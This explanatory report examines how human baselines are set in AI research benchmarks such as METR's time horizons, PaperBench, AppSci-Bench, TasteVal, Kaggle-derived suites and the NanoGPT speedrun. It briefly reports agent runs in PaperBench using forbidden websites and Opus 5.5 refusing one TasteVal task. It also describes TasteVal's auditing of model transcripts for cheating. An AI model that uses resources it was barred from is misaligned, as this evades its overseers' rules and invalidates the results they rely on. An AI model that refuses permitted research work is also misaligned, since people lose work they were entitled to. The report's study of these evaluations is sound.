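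*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as they typically vary between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

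This difference between the level and the trend supports METR's ban. A fixed unaided baseline can make every agent's horizon wrong by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unaffected. Letting baseliners' tools improve every year would distort the growth rate, and that would affect forecasts more. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving all the horizons would delay the date when agents are forecast to reach a horizon of one working month by about 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

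A ban keeps only the tools constant, though. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the human time estimates of 26. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR had not changed its rule on AI help. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that the available data cannot rule out. This would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could alter the trend.

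Even with perfect human times, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability, or a small error in measuring it, produces a large change in the time horizon.

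Human data is scarcest for long tasks, which matter most for current agents. *Time Horizon 1.1* has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them. Most HCAST baseliners had to stop at eight hours, so those five may well be RE-Bench tasks, where people had AI tools. If so, METR's suite has almost no measured times for unaided people on tasks that long.

The other 26 long tasks have estimated times. Kwa and colleagues based their own estimates partly on the lengths of similar tasks and partly on quality-assurance runs that did not follow the strict baseline conditions. An estimate reflects work without AI tools only if the estimator had in mind a person working without them. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

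METR's human times are also poor estimates of how long the same work takes today. METR thinks they probably overstate the time an expert would need, because people usually know far more about their own projects than its baseliners knew about the tasks. This gap should be smaller on HCAST than the 5- to 18-fold gap found on METR's repository, since METR designed HCAST tasks to need little context. But a professional today may also have a coding agent, and any time it saves widens the gap. Estimating current working times would require new trials in which people use their usual AI tools.

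## Human trials that allowed AI assistants

Trials that let human baseliners use AI varied in how closely they controlled that use. PaperBench let participants choose their own assistant, AppSci-Bench gave everyone the same one, and TasteVal also restricted what people could use it for.

| Trial | People | AI help they could use | AI system they were up against |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues, April 2025 | 8 people, 4 papers | Any assistant, for anything | OpenAI's o1, working alone |
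| *AppSci-Bench*, November 2026 | 2 people on each of 7 tasks | Claude Code with Opus 4.8, for anything | Opus 4.8, working alone |
| TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026 | 24 people, 8 tasks | A coding agent running on Opus 4.8, for implementation only | 20 models, each directing the same coding agent |

### PaperBench's open permission

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were studying for a machine learning PhD, at universities including Berkeley and Cambridge. Recruits had to pass a CV screen and a technical test. The trial used four of the benchmark's 20 papers, and the organisers matched participants with the papers they felt most confident about replicating. Participants could work however they liked, except that they could not use the websites blocked for their paper.

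After a week, the organisers graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue. The human score therefore represents a strong researcher on a well-suited paper rather than a typical attempt. On three of the papers, the best attempts met an average of 41.4% of the replication requirements, by weight, after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The organisers left the fourth paper out of the average because the human attempt stopped at 24 hours.

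Counting only the best of three attempts favours the humans, because o1's score appears to be an average over three runs. Starace and colleagues also list o1's individual results from shorter, 12-hour runs. On the same three papers, those runs average 20.0%, while the best run on each paper averages 25.6%. A similar increase would raise o1's score from 26.6% to about 32%, so using the humans' best attempts may account for over a third of the gap between them and o1.

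The result also depends on how long the trial lasts. o1 wrote a lot of code quickly and led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 only after 24 hours, so o1 would have been ahead in a trial that ended after one working day.

People's lead over o1 was proportionally largest on the hardest requirements. Their best attempts scored 72.4% on writing correct code, 20.4% on getting it to run as required, and 8.9% on matching the paper's results. In its 36-hour runs, o1 scored 42.4%, 7.4% and 1.4%, although its scores seem to cover all 20 papers and the human scores only three.

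Starace and colleagues do not report how much of the human code came from an assistant. Participants recorded their hours in timesheets, but there is no record in the paper of which assistants they used, how often or for what. One person may have written everything by hand while another pasted whole sections of the paper they were replicating into ChatGPT. Some may have used o1 itself, which ChatGPT offered to subscribers from December 2024.

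The 41.4% is therefore an assisted baseline with an unknown amount of assistance. It shows that o1 alone did worse than strong researchers who were free to use the AI tools of the time, but not how those researchers would have done without AI. o1 would have matched the same researchers working without AI only if the assistants had raised human scores by 56% (41.4 ÷ 26.6 = 1.56), which seems unlikely for the chat assistants and autocomplete of early 2025. If o1 is also scored on its best of three runs, the gain needed falls to 29%, which is harder to rule out. Recording AI use in an extra column on the timesheet would have reduced this uncertainty with almost no extra effort.

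The rule about blocked websites was easier to enforce on agents than on people. A program searched the agents' logs for blocked addresses, and a person then reviewed each hit. Of 646 runs, 10 had used a blocked resource, and the organisers set the scores for those runs to zero. In the published results, six of these runs were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. None were by o1, so the disqualifications do not affect the comparison between o1 and people.

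Participants had to obey the same rule, but Starace and colleagues describe no similar check on their browsing. Unrestricted use of AI assistants could also expose participants to the original authors' code. An assistant with web search could fetch it without the participant noticing, and one that had seen it in training could reproduce parts from memory. The organisers thought memorisation was unlikely to have affected the models of the time, because the papers were recent, but warned that it might affect later ones.

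### The same model on both sides

*AppSci-Bench* removes the uncertainty about which assistant people had by specifying Opus 4.8 for people and the agent alike.

The tasks are closer to applied engineering than to frontier research. In each, the participant builds an AI agent for a business, such as one that flags faulty invoices or changes airline bookings. The instructions are deliberately incomplete, so the participant has to question a simulated business user, a language model that gives details only when asked. The participant then builds, tests and submits the agent, and the benchmark scores it on cases the participant has not seen.

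Giving people the same model they are compared against makes it easier to isolate what a person adds. In PaperBench, the gap between people and o1 could come from the people or from an assistant that was better than o1 at some of the work. In AppSci-Bench, both sides have Opus 4.8's knowledge and coding ability, so a higher human score should come from the person's questions, decisions and checking. The comparison therefore measures A/HA rather than Opus 4.8's capability.

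Two people attempted each task, and neither had designed it. The results below are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the agent's average over three attempts.

| Task for which participants built an agent | Two people with Opus 4.8 | Their average | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Reviewing contracts for violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
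| Banking support | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Airline reservations | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Answering questions from customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

People's average score was higher than that of Opus 4.8 alone on four of the seven tasks and lower on the other three. Across all seven, people averaged 0.58 and the agent 0.54, so the ratio of the agent's score to theirs (A/HA) was about 0.93. The agent outscored the better of the two people only on the slide-making task.

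Two attempts per task are far too few to conclude much about any single task. On every task except invoices, the gap between the two people's scores was larger than the gap between their average and the agent's score. On contract review, for example, their scores were 0.23 apart, and their average was 0.19 above the agent's score. The standard 95% confidence interval for that average is plus or minus 1.46, which is wider than the whole scale.

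Across the seven tasks, the average human lead is 0.04, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.18 if the tasks are treated as a random sample. The data are therefore consistent with people improving Opus 4.8's results by a third, adding nothing, or making them worse.

The people and the agent used the same model but different scaffolds. People worked in Claude Code, while the agent ran in AppSci-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. AppSci-Bench separately tested Opus 4.8 unattended in Claude Code, and the scaffold made a large difference. The task-by-task results for those runs use a stricter measure, which takes the lowest score from three attempts at each test case before averaging. On that measure, switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.8's score from 25% to 81% on invoices and from 17% to 53% on contract review.

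People had their largest leads on those two tasks, but much of the apparent human contribution there may have come from Claude Code. On contract review, AppSci-Bench also reports a fault in its own scaffold. A coordinating model writes instructions for a second model that does the coding, and it sometimes left out the name of the field that holds the document. In one Opus 4.8 attempt, the finished agent never read the contract it was supposed to review.

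With Claude Code, Opus 4.8's score rose from 35% to 43% across all tasks. On airline reservations it fell from 49% to zero, because one of three attempts failed and the stricter measure counts a failed attempt as zero on every case. The unattended Claude Code runs would still have been a better match for the human attempts if AppSci-Bench had reported their ordinary average on each task.

People may also have made the results more reliable. On invoices, both people scored 0.99, while the agent's three attempts varied so much (0.72 ± 0.38) that at least one must have gone badly wrong. A person who tries out the finished agent has a good chance of spotting such a failure. Participants could also run a test to check whether their agent was connected correctly to the scoring system.

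The interviews provide the clearest evidence of a human contribution. People uncovered 83% of the requirements that the simulated user withheld, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. They typically asked the user more than 20 questions and kept returning with new ones, while the agent tended to ask its questions before building.

Better questions probably raised scores. On the three tasks where the two people uncovered different shares of the requirements, the one who uncovered more scored higher. When the organisers gave Opus 4.8 all the requirements at the start, its score on the stricter measure rose by 7 points in one version of the scaffold and 20 in another. But good questions were not enough by themselves. Both people on the contract task uncovered every requirement and still scored 0.43 and 0.66.

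AppSci-Bench had no unaided group, so its results cannot show how much Opus 4.8 helped the people. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark, can measure the effect of AI assistance because each of its 45 participants did two tasks without AI and two with GitHub Copilot. The organisers also ran Copilot alone, which gives all three scores (H, HA and A). Because the same people worked under both human conditions, a difference in skill between two groups cannot be mistaken for uplift. However, the participants were students and recent graduates working on programming tasks, so the results would not apply directly to machine learning research.

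### A coding agent that people and models share

Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same assistant to human experts and AI models, and restricted what it could do. They wanted to measure experimental taste, which they define as skill in designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert attempted one of the eight tasks once, and each of the 20 models attempted every task six times.

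In TasteVal, whoever makes the research decisions is called the researcher, whether a person or a model. The coding agent, or coder, is always Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code. A round of work goes as follows:

1. The researcher writes a description of an experiment.
2. A checking model rejects the description if it is too vague, dictates code or would reveal the test data. A rejected description uses none of the compute budget.
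3. The coder writes the program and runs it on one GPU. The researcher can watch the results come in, cancel the experiment, or ask another model how the coder is getting on.
4. The coder scores the result and writes a report, and a further model checks the report for test scores and research advice.
5. The researcher reads the report and decides what to try next.

Because people and models share the coder, the results do not depend on their own programming skill. An expert with good ideas is not held back by slow programming, and a new model gets no advantage from writing better code than older ones. Both also get coding help of the same quality, which AppSci-Bench could not guarantee because its people and its agent used different scaffolds.

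Jaffe and Sherburn also did not tell the coder whether it was working for a person or a model. This should stop it from deliberately treating them differently. The coder may still have been able to infer which it was from the writing, and a vague or unusual description could lead to a worse implementation whoever wrote it.

Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. The organisers gave them only a high-level summary of the problem, so they could not plan specific experiments in advance. Such preparation is a sensible way to reduce people's disadvantage in background knowledge, but few trials include it. The models had no separate preparation period, but they could search the web during the task and generate text without limit between experiments.

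### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the experts need to reach a score ÷ compute the model needs to reach it

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the GPU-hours each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. In their example, an expert uses the full 40 GPU-hours to reach a normalised score of 1. A model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model had instead finished at 0.6, and the expert had reached 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

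A multiplier of 2 means that the model gets the same result in half the time on the same hardware. This doesn't imply that it would need only half as many GPUs, because each researcher runs one experiment at a time and learns from it before choosing the next.

The measure does not reflect how far a model exceeds the expert's final score. In the example, the multiplier would be 2 whether the model finished at 1.5 or 1.1. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also report a performance multiplier, which compares final scores without accounting for compute. In the example, it is 1.5.

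Opus 5.5, the best model tested, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it matched the experts with less than half the compute. Its performance multiplier was 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31), meaning its final results were only 14% better. The gap between the model and the experts therefore looks much larger when measured by compute than by final results.

The two measures also give different trends. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. One likely reason is that scores improve slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better model can pass the experts' final score many hours earlier.

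Each task's baseline is the best human attempt, while a model's result is the average of its attempts. The curve used to calculate the multiplier is an even harder comparison for the model, because at each score it uses the least compute that any of the task's experts needed. Opus 5.5's multiplier over a typical expert should therefore be higher than 2.30.

The confidence interval doesn't account for variation among the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, but they kept the experts' curves fixed. With an average of three experts per task, one unusually good or bad recruit could change a curve a lot. A different group of 24 experts might have given a noticeably different multiplier, and the lower end of the interval is already close to 1.

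The 2.30 multiplier also comes from an indirect comparison. Measuring against the experts works poorly once a model has passed their best scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the slightly older Opus 5.0 and converted the result into human units. The conversion relies on other models that they could measure against both the experts and Opus 5.0, and the conversion factor varied up to ninefold between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused to do one of the eight tasks. Scoring everyone on the other seven lowered its multiplier only slightly, to 2.25.

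The researchers and the AI models worked differently, which the scores do not reflect. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. People usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment. The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5.

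Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify the final submissions by novelty, and none from people or models contained a component that was new to the literature. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe, and 8% modified a known technique.

Another experiment shows why models and human experts need to be tested under the same conditions. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation data from Opus 5.0, because real research problems seldom come with a clean measure of progress. The model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But the experts had done only the ordinary version, in which they could see their scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound.

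### Whether the division of labour handicaps people

TasteVal's comparison is fair only if working through a coder suits people about as well as it suits models. A researcher who normally reads the code, plots the data and investigates odd results may be less effective when limited to written descriptions and reports.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether working through the coder reduces performance, but only on a model. They had Opus 4.8 do all eight tasks by writing and running its own code, and compared the results with those it got as a researcher working through the coder. The multiplier was 0.84 through the coder and 0.80 alone, a ratio of 1.05. The interval for that ratio is 0.69 to 1.67, so even for this model, working through the coder could have reduced efficiency by up to about 30% or raised it substantially.

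The result is even weaker evidence about people, because Opus 4.8 was instructing another copy of itself, which probably interprets a brief much as the writer intended. People had to learn what the coder needed and what the checking model would accept.

The records suggest that people found this harder. The checking model rejected 5.6 of the best experts' proposals per attempt, or about 12%, compared with 0.5 of Opus 5.5's, or about 2%. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals were too vague. People also asked far more questions about the coder's progress. All 24 asked at least one, and the median was 28 each. By comparison, 31% of the models' attempts included no such questions, and the median among the rest was 4.

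Jaffe and Sherburn do not see the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up hindered the experts, since a rejected proposal uses no GPU time and none of the experts ran out of time. These are good points, and the experts also improved with practice, with a rejection rate 69% lower in the last 10 GPU-hours than in the first 10. But an expert who cannot see the code may still miss a bug, or use compute on an experiment that a quick look at the data would have made unnecessary.

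The coder could also help people. Many researchers write code more slowly than Opus 4.8, so it may be a large improvement on working by hand. In 2026, the more relevant comparison is with an expert who uses a coding agent freely and can inspect and change its work. If that freedom made people 1.5 times as efficient and did nothing for the models, Opus 5.5's multiplier would fall from 2.30 to about 1.5. People would have to become 2.3 times as efficient to eliminate its lead.

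Running the same check on people would settle much of this. A few experts could each do one task through the coder and another with direct access to the code, with half of them using the coder first. Participants currently learn the format during the scored attempt, so a practice task beforehand would also reduce the effect of that learning.

### Policing the ban on AI advice

Without the ban on AI help with research decisions, an expert could have given the whole problem to a strong model and submitted its suggestions, in which case the trial would not have measured human taste.

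Jaffe and Sherburn describe the rules for researchers in detail. Both people and models may not run experiment code, specify how to write it, or read the coder's program, and they must use the whole compute budget. But the paper doesn't include separate instructions for the experts or explain how the organisers enforced the AI ban. For the models, by contrast, the organisers blocked commands that would let them run their own experiments, reviewed their transcripts for attempts to get around this, and had another model audit every attempt for cheating.

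The checks on descriptions and reports do not fill this gap, because they control what passes between the researcher and the coder but do not establish where an idea came from. An expert could have used another device to ask a chatbot for the next experiment, then pasted in the answer. The checking model would probably have accepted it, since a chatbot's proposal is likely to be clear and complete. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, so they had plenty of time to do this.

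The wording also leaves some uses unclear. It covers designing experiments and interpreting results but does not mention reading, so an expert might reasonably have thought it acceptable to have a chatbot summarise papers for the literature review. Doing so would affect the design of later experiments, though less directly than asking the chatbot for a design.

Any undetected use of AI would probably have made the experts stronger and Opus 5.5's multiplier too low, so cheating is unlikely to explain the model's lead. If the experts followed the rule, the multiplier of 2.30 compares Opus 5.5 with people who had excellent help with coding but none with research decisions. An expert who could also ask Opus 5.5 what to try next might be much harder to beat.

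## Competition results and public records, where the evaluator set no rules

Paying experts to attempt research tasks is expensive, so many benchmarks use a human score that already exists. The people who produced it were trying to win a contest or publish a paper. No evaluator chose their tools, hours or hardware, and usually nobody recorded these details.

*MLE-BENCH* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with past entrants on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with the winners of competitions held at research conferences. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) and *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took their human scores from published papers.

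| Benchmark | Human score | Limits on each agent attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Medal thresholds from 75 Kaggle leaderboards | 24 hours, one A10 GPU |
| MLRC-Bench | Best entry in each of 7 competitions | 5 hours (10 on one task), one GPU with 16 or 48 GB of memory |
| AIRS-Bench | Best published result on each of 20 tasks | 24 hours, one H200 GPU |
| ResearchGym | The authors' own result from each of 5 papers | 12 to 24 hours, $10 to $20 of model use, one A100 GPU |

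### Kaggle medals as the human standard

Kaggle ranks teams by how well their models predict unseen data, and awards medals by rank. In a competition with 1,000 or more teams, the top 10% receive a bronze medal or better. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues look up where an agent's score would have placed on the final leaderboard. Their headline figure is the share of attempts that would have won any medal, which was 16.9% for their best agent, running on OpenAI's o1-preview.

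The medallists had worked under very different conditions from the agent. The agent had 24 hours and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, whereas Kaggle competitors often have weeks or months. Kaggle gives them free use of a smaller GPU, the 16 GB P100, but many also use their own hardware. They can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time, while the agent could only check that its file was valid. They can also reuse code that other competitors share on the site, but the agent was not allowed to look at solutions online.

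Other differences favour the agents, which can use methods and pretrained models that did not exist when the older competitions closed. The test data often differs too, because Kaggle keeps many test sets private and the researchers had to build new ones from the public training data. They checked that sample and gold-medal submissions still scored about as expected from the leaderboards.

The researchers also tested whether more resources would help an agent running on GPT-4o. Extending the time limit from 24 to 100 hours raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. Hardware made no clear difference, with rates of 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. The researchers found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. The 24-hour limit therefore explains only a little of GPT-4o's shortfall, though a stronger agent might make better use of extra time and hardware. Nobody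 can run the matching experiment on people, which would mean repeating the competitions with every team limited to 24 hours and one GPU.

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) still uses the same human thresholds, reporting medal rates and the share of tasks on which a model beats the median competitor. It covers a subset of 22 competitions, and each agent had 12 hours on an H200, which has about six times the memory of an A10 and is several times as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals on 77.3% of tasks. That figure is not directly comparable with o1-preview's 16.9%, because the hardware, time limit and selection of tasks all changed.

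### Comparing agents with winners and published authors

Zhang and colleagues normalise scores as TasteVal does, but with the top competition entry at 100. Their best agent averaged 9.3 on this scale. They argue that explicit limits on runtime and GPU memory make the evaluation fair by preventing agents from using excessive compute. The limits make agents comparable with one another, but the researchers based them on their own hardware, not on what the winners had used.

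One of the seven competitions was the 2023 KDD Cup, a contest in recommending products to shoppers. Jon Peddie Research's *Team Nvidia sweeps 2023 KDD Cup ML competition* describes the winners as an Nvidia team with four members ranked grandmaster, the highest rank on Kaggle. They were professional competitors employed by the leading maker of AI chips. The best agent on this task, which had five hours and one 16 GB GPU, closed 3% of the gap to the top entry.

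Even when a contest limits compute, the limit may cover only the final run. The ARC Prize 2025, a Kaggle contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had a tight runtime limit for submissions. NVIDIA says its winning team moved the heavy reasoning offline, using language models to prepare training data in advance.

Using a winning entry as the baseline also favours people more than PaperBench's best of three attempts did, because the winner is selected from many more entries. If the scores of 1,000 teams were normally distributed, the top score would be expected to lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Zhang and colleagues partly offset this by reporting the best of eight agent attempts, but eight attempts by one agent probably vary less than entries from hundreds of teams.

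Published results raise the same problem, since the researchers who produced them had their own budgets and could spend months on failed ideas. Lupidi and colleagues looked for the best published result on each of 20 tasks and replaced it if they found a better one. Agents beat that result on four tasks. Lupidi and colleagues suspect that some of the other tasks needed more time or compute than 24 hours on one GPU, but they kept the same limits for every task.

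Sometimes the authors also had better materials than the agents. On one AIRS-Bench task, a set of school-level maths word problems, the published result comes from a method for prompting large language models, but the newest pretrained model stored for the agents dated from 2021. A gap on this task could therefore reflect the models available to each side as much as their research skill.

Garikaparthi and colleagues removed each paper's new method from its code and asked agents to invent one that worked as well. When they put the original method back, it gave roughly the published scores in their environment. This shows that the finished method fits the available hardware, but not that anyone could have discovered it in 12 hours. Time was probably not the main obstacle for their GPT-5 agent, because giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

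These human comparisons can also mislead because they divide the agent's score by the authors' score without adjusting for the starting solution. On a task about learning new image classes over time, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4% and the authors' was 88.0%, so the agent reached 91% of the human result. But the best method already in the code the agent received scored 86.8%. On MLRC-Bench's scale, where that method would score 0 and the authors' 100, the agent would score about −500.

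### What the date of an entry reveals

When there is no record of the tools people used, the date of an entry is often the best evidence of whether they had AI help. GitHub Copilot appeared as a preview in mid-2021, ChatGPT in November 2022 and Claude Code in early 2025. Readers can therefore assume by default that competition entries from before mid-2021 had no AI help. Entries from the next few years may include help from autocomplete or a chat assistant, and an agent may have written most of the code in recent ones.

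MLE-bench spans the first two periods. It includes a 2020 competition on the stability of mRNA vaccines and a 2023 competition on detecting ink in ancient scrolls, when competitors already had ChatGPT. The researchers saved the leaderboards between May and August 2024, so none of the medal thresholds reflects the coding agents that came later. The thresholds mix unaided and lightly assisted results, and are much closer to H, the unaided score, than to what people could achieve with current tools.

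"Unaided" here means only that people had no language-model assistant. Software that automatically selects and tunes models existed before those assistants. Google Cloud entered its own product of this kind as a benchmark in a 2019 competition, where it beat more than 90% of each day's submissions for about the first two weeks.

The AI tools that a published paper's authors could have used depend on when they did the work. Three of ResearchGym's five papers appeared at ICLR 2025, which had an October 2024 submission deadline, so their authors probably had chat assistants but not today's coding agents. AIRS-Bench dates the result on maths word problems to 2026, when a journal published it, but the preprint appeared in April 2024.

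The older the entries, the more confident an evaluator can be that people worked without AI. But older entries also give the agent a greater advantage from newer methods, and their solutions have had more time to enter its training data. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues found no sign that familiarity with a competition raised GPT-4o's score, but they do not guarantee the same for later models.

### Kaggle's rules on AI tools and compute

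Kaggle's rules vary between competitions, so an evaluator has to check the rules for each one. *The Kaggle Book* advises entrants to read the rules on matters such as external data and daily submission limits. Entrants can usually download the data and train models on any machine, though some competitions require them to use Kaggle's online notebooks.

Many contest rules include a clause on AI tools that was written before coding agents existed. The Learning Agency, which runs education data contests, lets participants use "automated machine learning tools" such as Google AutoML if they have a suitable licence. HeroX, a contest platform, uses almost the same wording. The clause does not mention chat assistants or coding agents, but it gives an organiser little basis for excluding them.

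People win Kaggle competitions with these tools and disclose it. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* is a first-hand account of winning a March 2026 contest to predict which telecom customers would leave. The winner directed three language models, which wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The final entry combined 150 of the models produced in those experiments.

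An agent-assisted entry affects a benchmark more if the human score is the winning result than if it is a medal threshold. Suppose 1,000 teams enter and 20 from the middle of the field use agents to jump to the top. The winning score is then an assisted one, but the bronze threshold, at rank 100, rises only to the score of the team that would otherwise have finished 80th. Medal thresholds from new competitions will stay fairly close to unaided performance only while few competitors use agents, which is unlikely to be the case in 2026.

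Other organisers' rules differ widely. Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* prohibits automated machine learning tools. DrivenData barred participants in one 2026 contest from using Codex and ChatGPT, but only because those services may retain confidential data. Participants could still download a language model and run it themselves, so a contest that bans ChatGPT may not produce a baseline free of AI assistance.

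ML Marathon, a 2026 contest run on Kaggle at the University of Wisconsin, has the most useful rule for evaluators. Its *Code of Conduct & Rules* describes coding agents as "allowed and expected" and requires each team to report which tools and models it used and where it did the work. An evaluator could use those reports to separate heavily assisted entries from the rest, although the information would be self-reported.

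### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Each record is a new version of the training code. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Four of the records, from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person:

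- Record 32: Hiverge improved how the work is spread across GPUs.
- Record 60: Locus merged several steps of the error calculation into one GPU program.
- Record 69: Aster improved how GPU programs access memory.
- Record 72: Station changed the training schedule. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR judged none of the four contributions to be a deep idea, but found them similar to other recent ones. It is unclear how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used. The human records have similar gaps, because the contest keeps only the attempts that worked. METR has had to estimate the labour cost, very roughly, at $2,500 for each further 1% improvement.

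Removing those four records would not leave a purely human history, because each record builds on the code before it and later contributors start from work that an agent helped to produce. Record 31 is the last one that credits only people and builds only on records that do the same. Another 42 later records name no agent, but they may contain agents' changes.

The credits probably understate AI help as well. All four named agents are specialised systems whose developers had good reason to publicise them, but someone who used Claude Code to write part of a record might never mention it. A record's date does not help much in ruling out AI help either, because the contest began 18 months after ChatGPT's release and no period can be assumed to be unaided. The earliest records are best treated as lightly assisted, and the recent ones as the work of an unknown mixture of people, assistants and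 agents.

The record is still useful as a measure of what a large community had achieved by a given date. METR suggests starting an agent from a chosen point in the history and comparing its progress with what people achieved from there. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) uses a similar approach. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent receives the previous record's code and tries to reproduce the next improvement. These improvements predate record 32, so none is even partly credited to an agent, but newer models may have seen the answers in training.

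Agents working alone have since overtaken people on a related track, where entrants try to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible. They may change only the optimiser (the rule for updating the model's weights) and a few training settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, Claude Code running on Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The project ran two coding agents for two weeks, using about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours in total.

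The result depends heavily on the time allowed. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers later runs by 18 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in a run of 8.7 days. Its best after 24 hours was 3,010, so under the 24-hour limit used in MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench, it would have lost to the human record from May. People had no deadline for setting that record and may have used AI themselves.

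### Contests that control the conditions

Some competitions standardize some of the resources participants use. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a 2026 Kaggle challenge on improving AI reasoning in which more than 4,000 teams started from the same open model and infrastructure. This makes the results easier to compare with an agent's, although teams could still differ in the AI help they used to develop their entries.

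The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) tested an AI system on the 2026 problems under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best student scored 498.27. The human score is clearly unaided. Compute was still unequal, because the system's 550-billion-parameter model needs far more than a contestant's computer can provide.

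Organisers can enforce such limits because the students work under supervision for a few hours at a time. Organisers of a months-long machine learning competition have no comparable control over AI use, because entrants work at home on their own hardware.

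## How much AI help changes human results, and whether a ban can be enforced

The best way to measure how much AI help changes human results, the ratio written earlier as HA/H, is a trial that randomly assigns AI access to people or tasks. METR has run two such trials with software developers. In the first, AI slowed the developers down. In the second, METR struggled to find people who would work without AI, and anyone planning an unaided baseline may have the same problem.

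### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks from their projects, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

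The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI, not even autocomplete that runs on a language model.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect by fitting this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

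The forecast corrects for how hard each task was, and β measures the effect of allowing AI. β was about 0.17, which means tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). Without the correction, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder.

Neither the developers nor the experts surveyed expected this result. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

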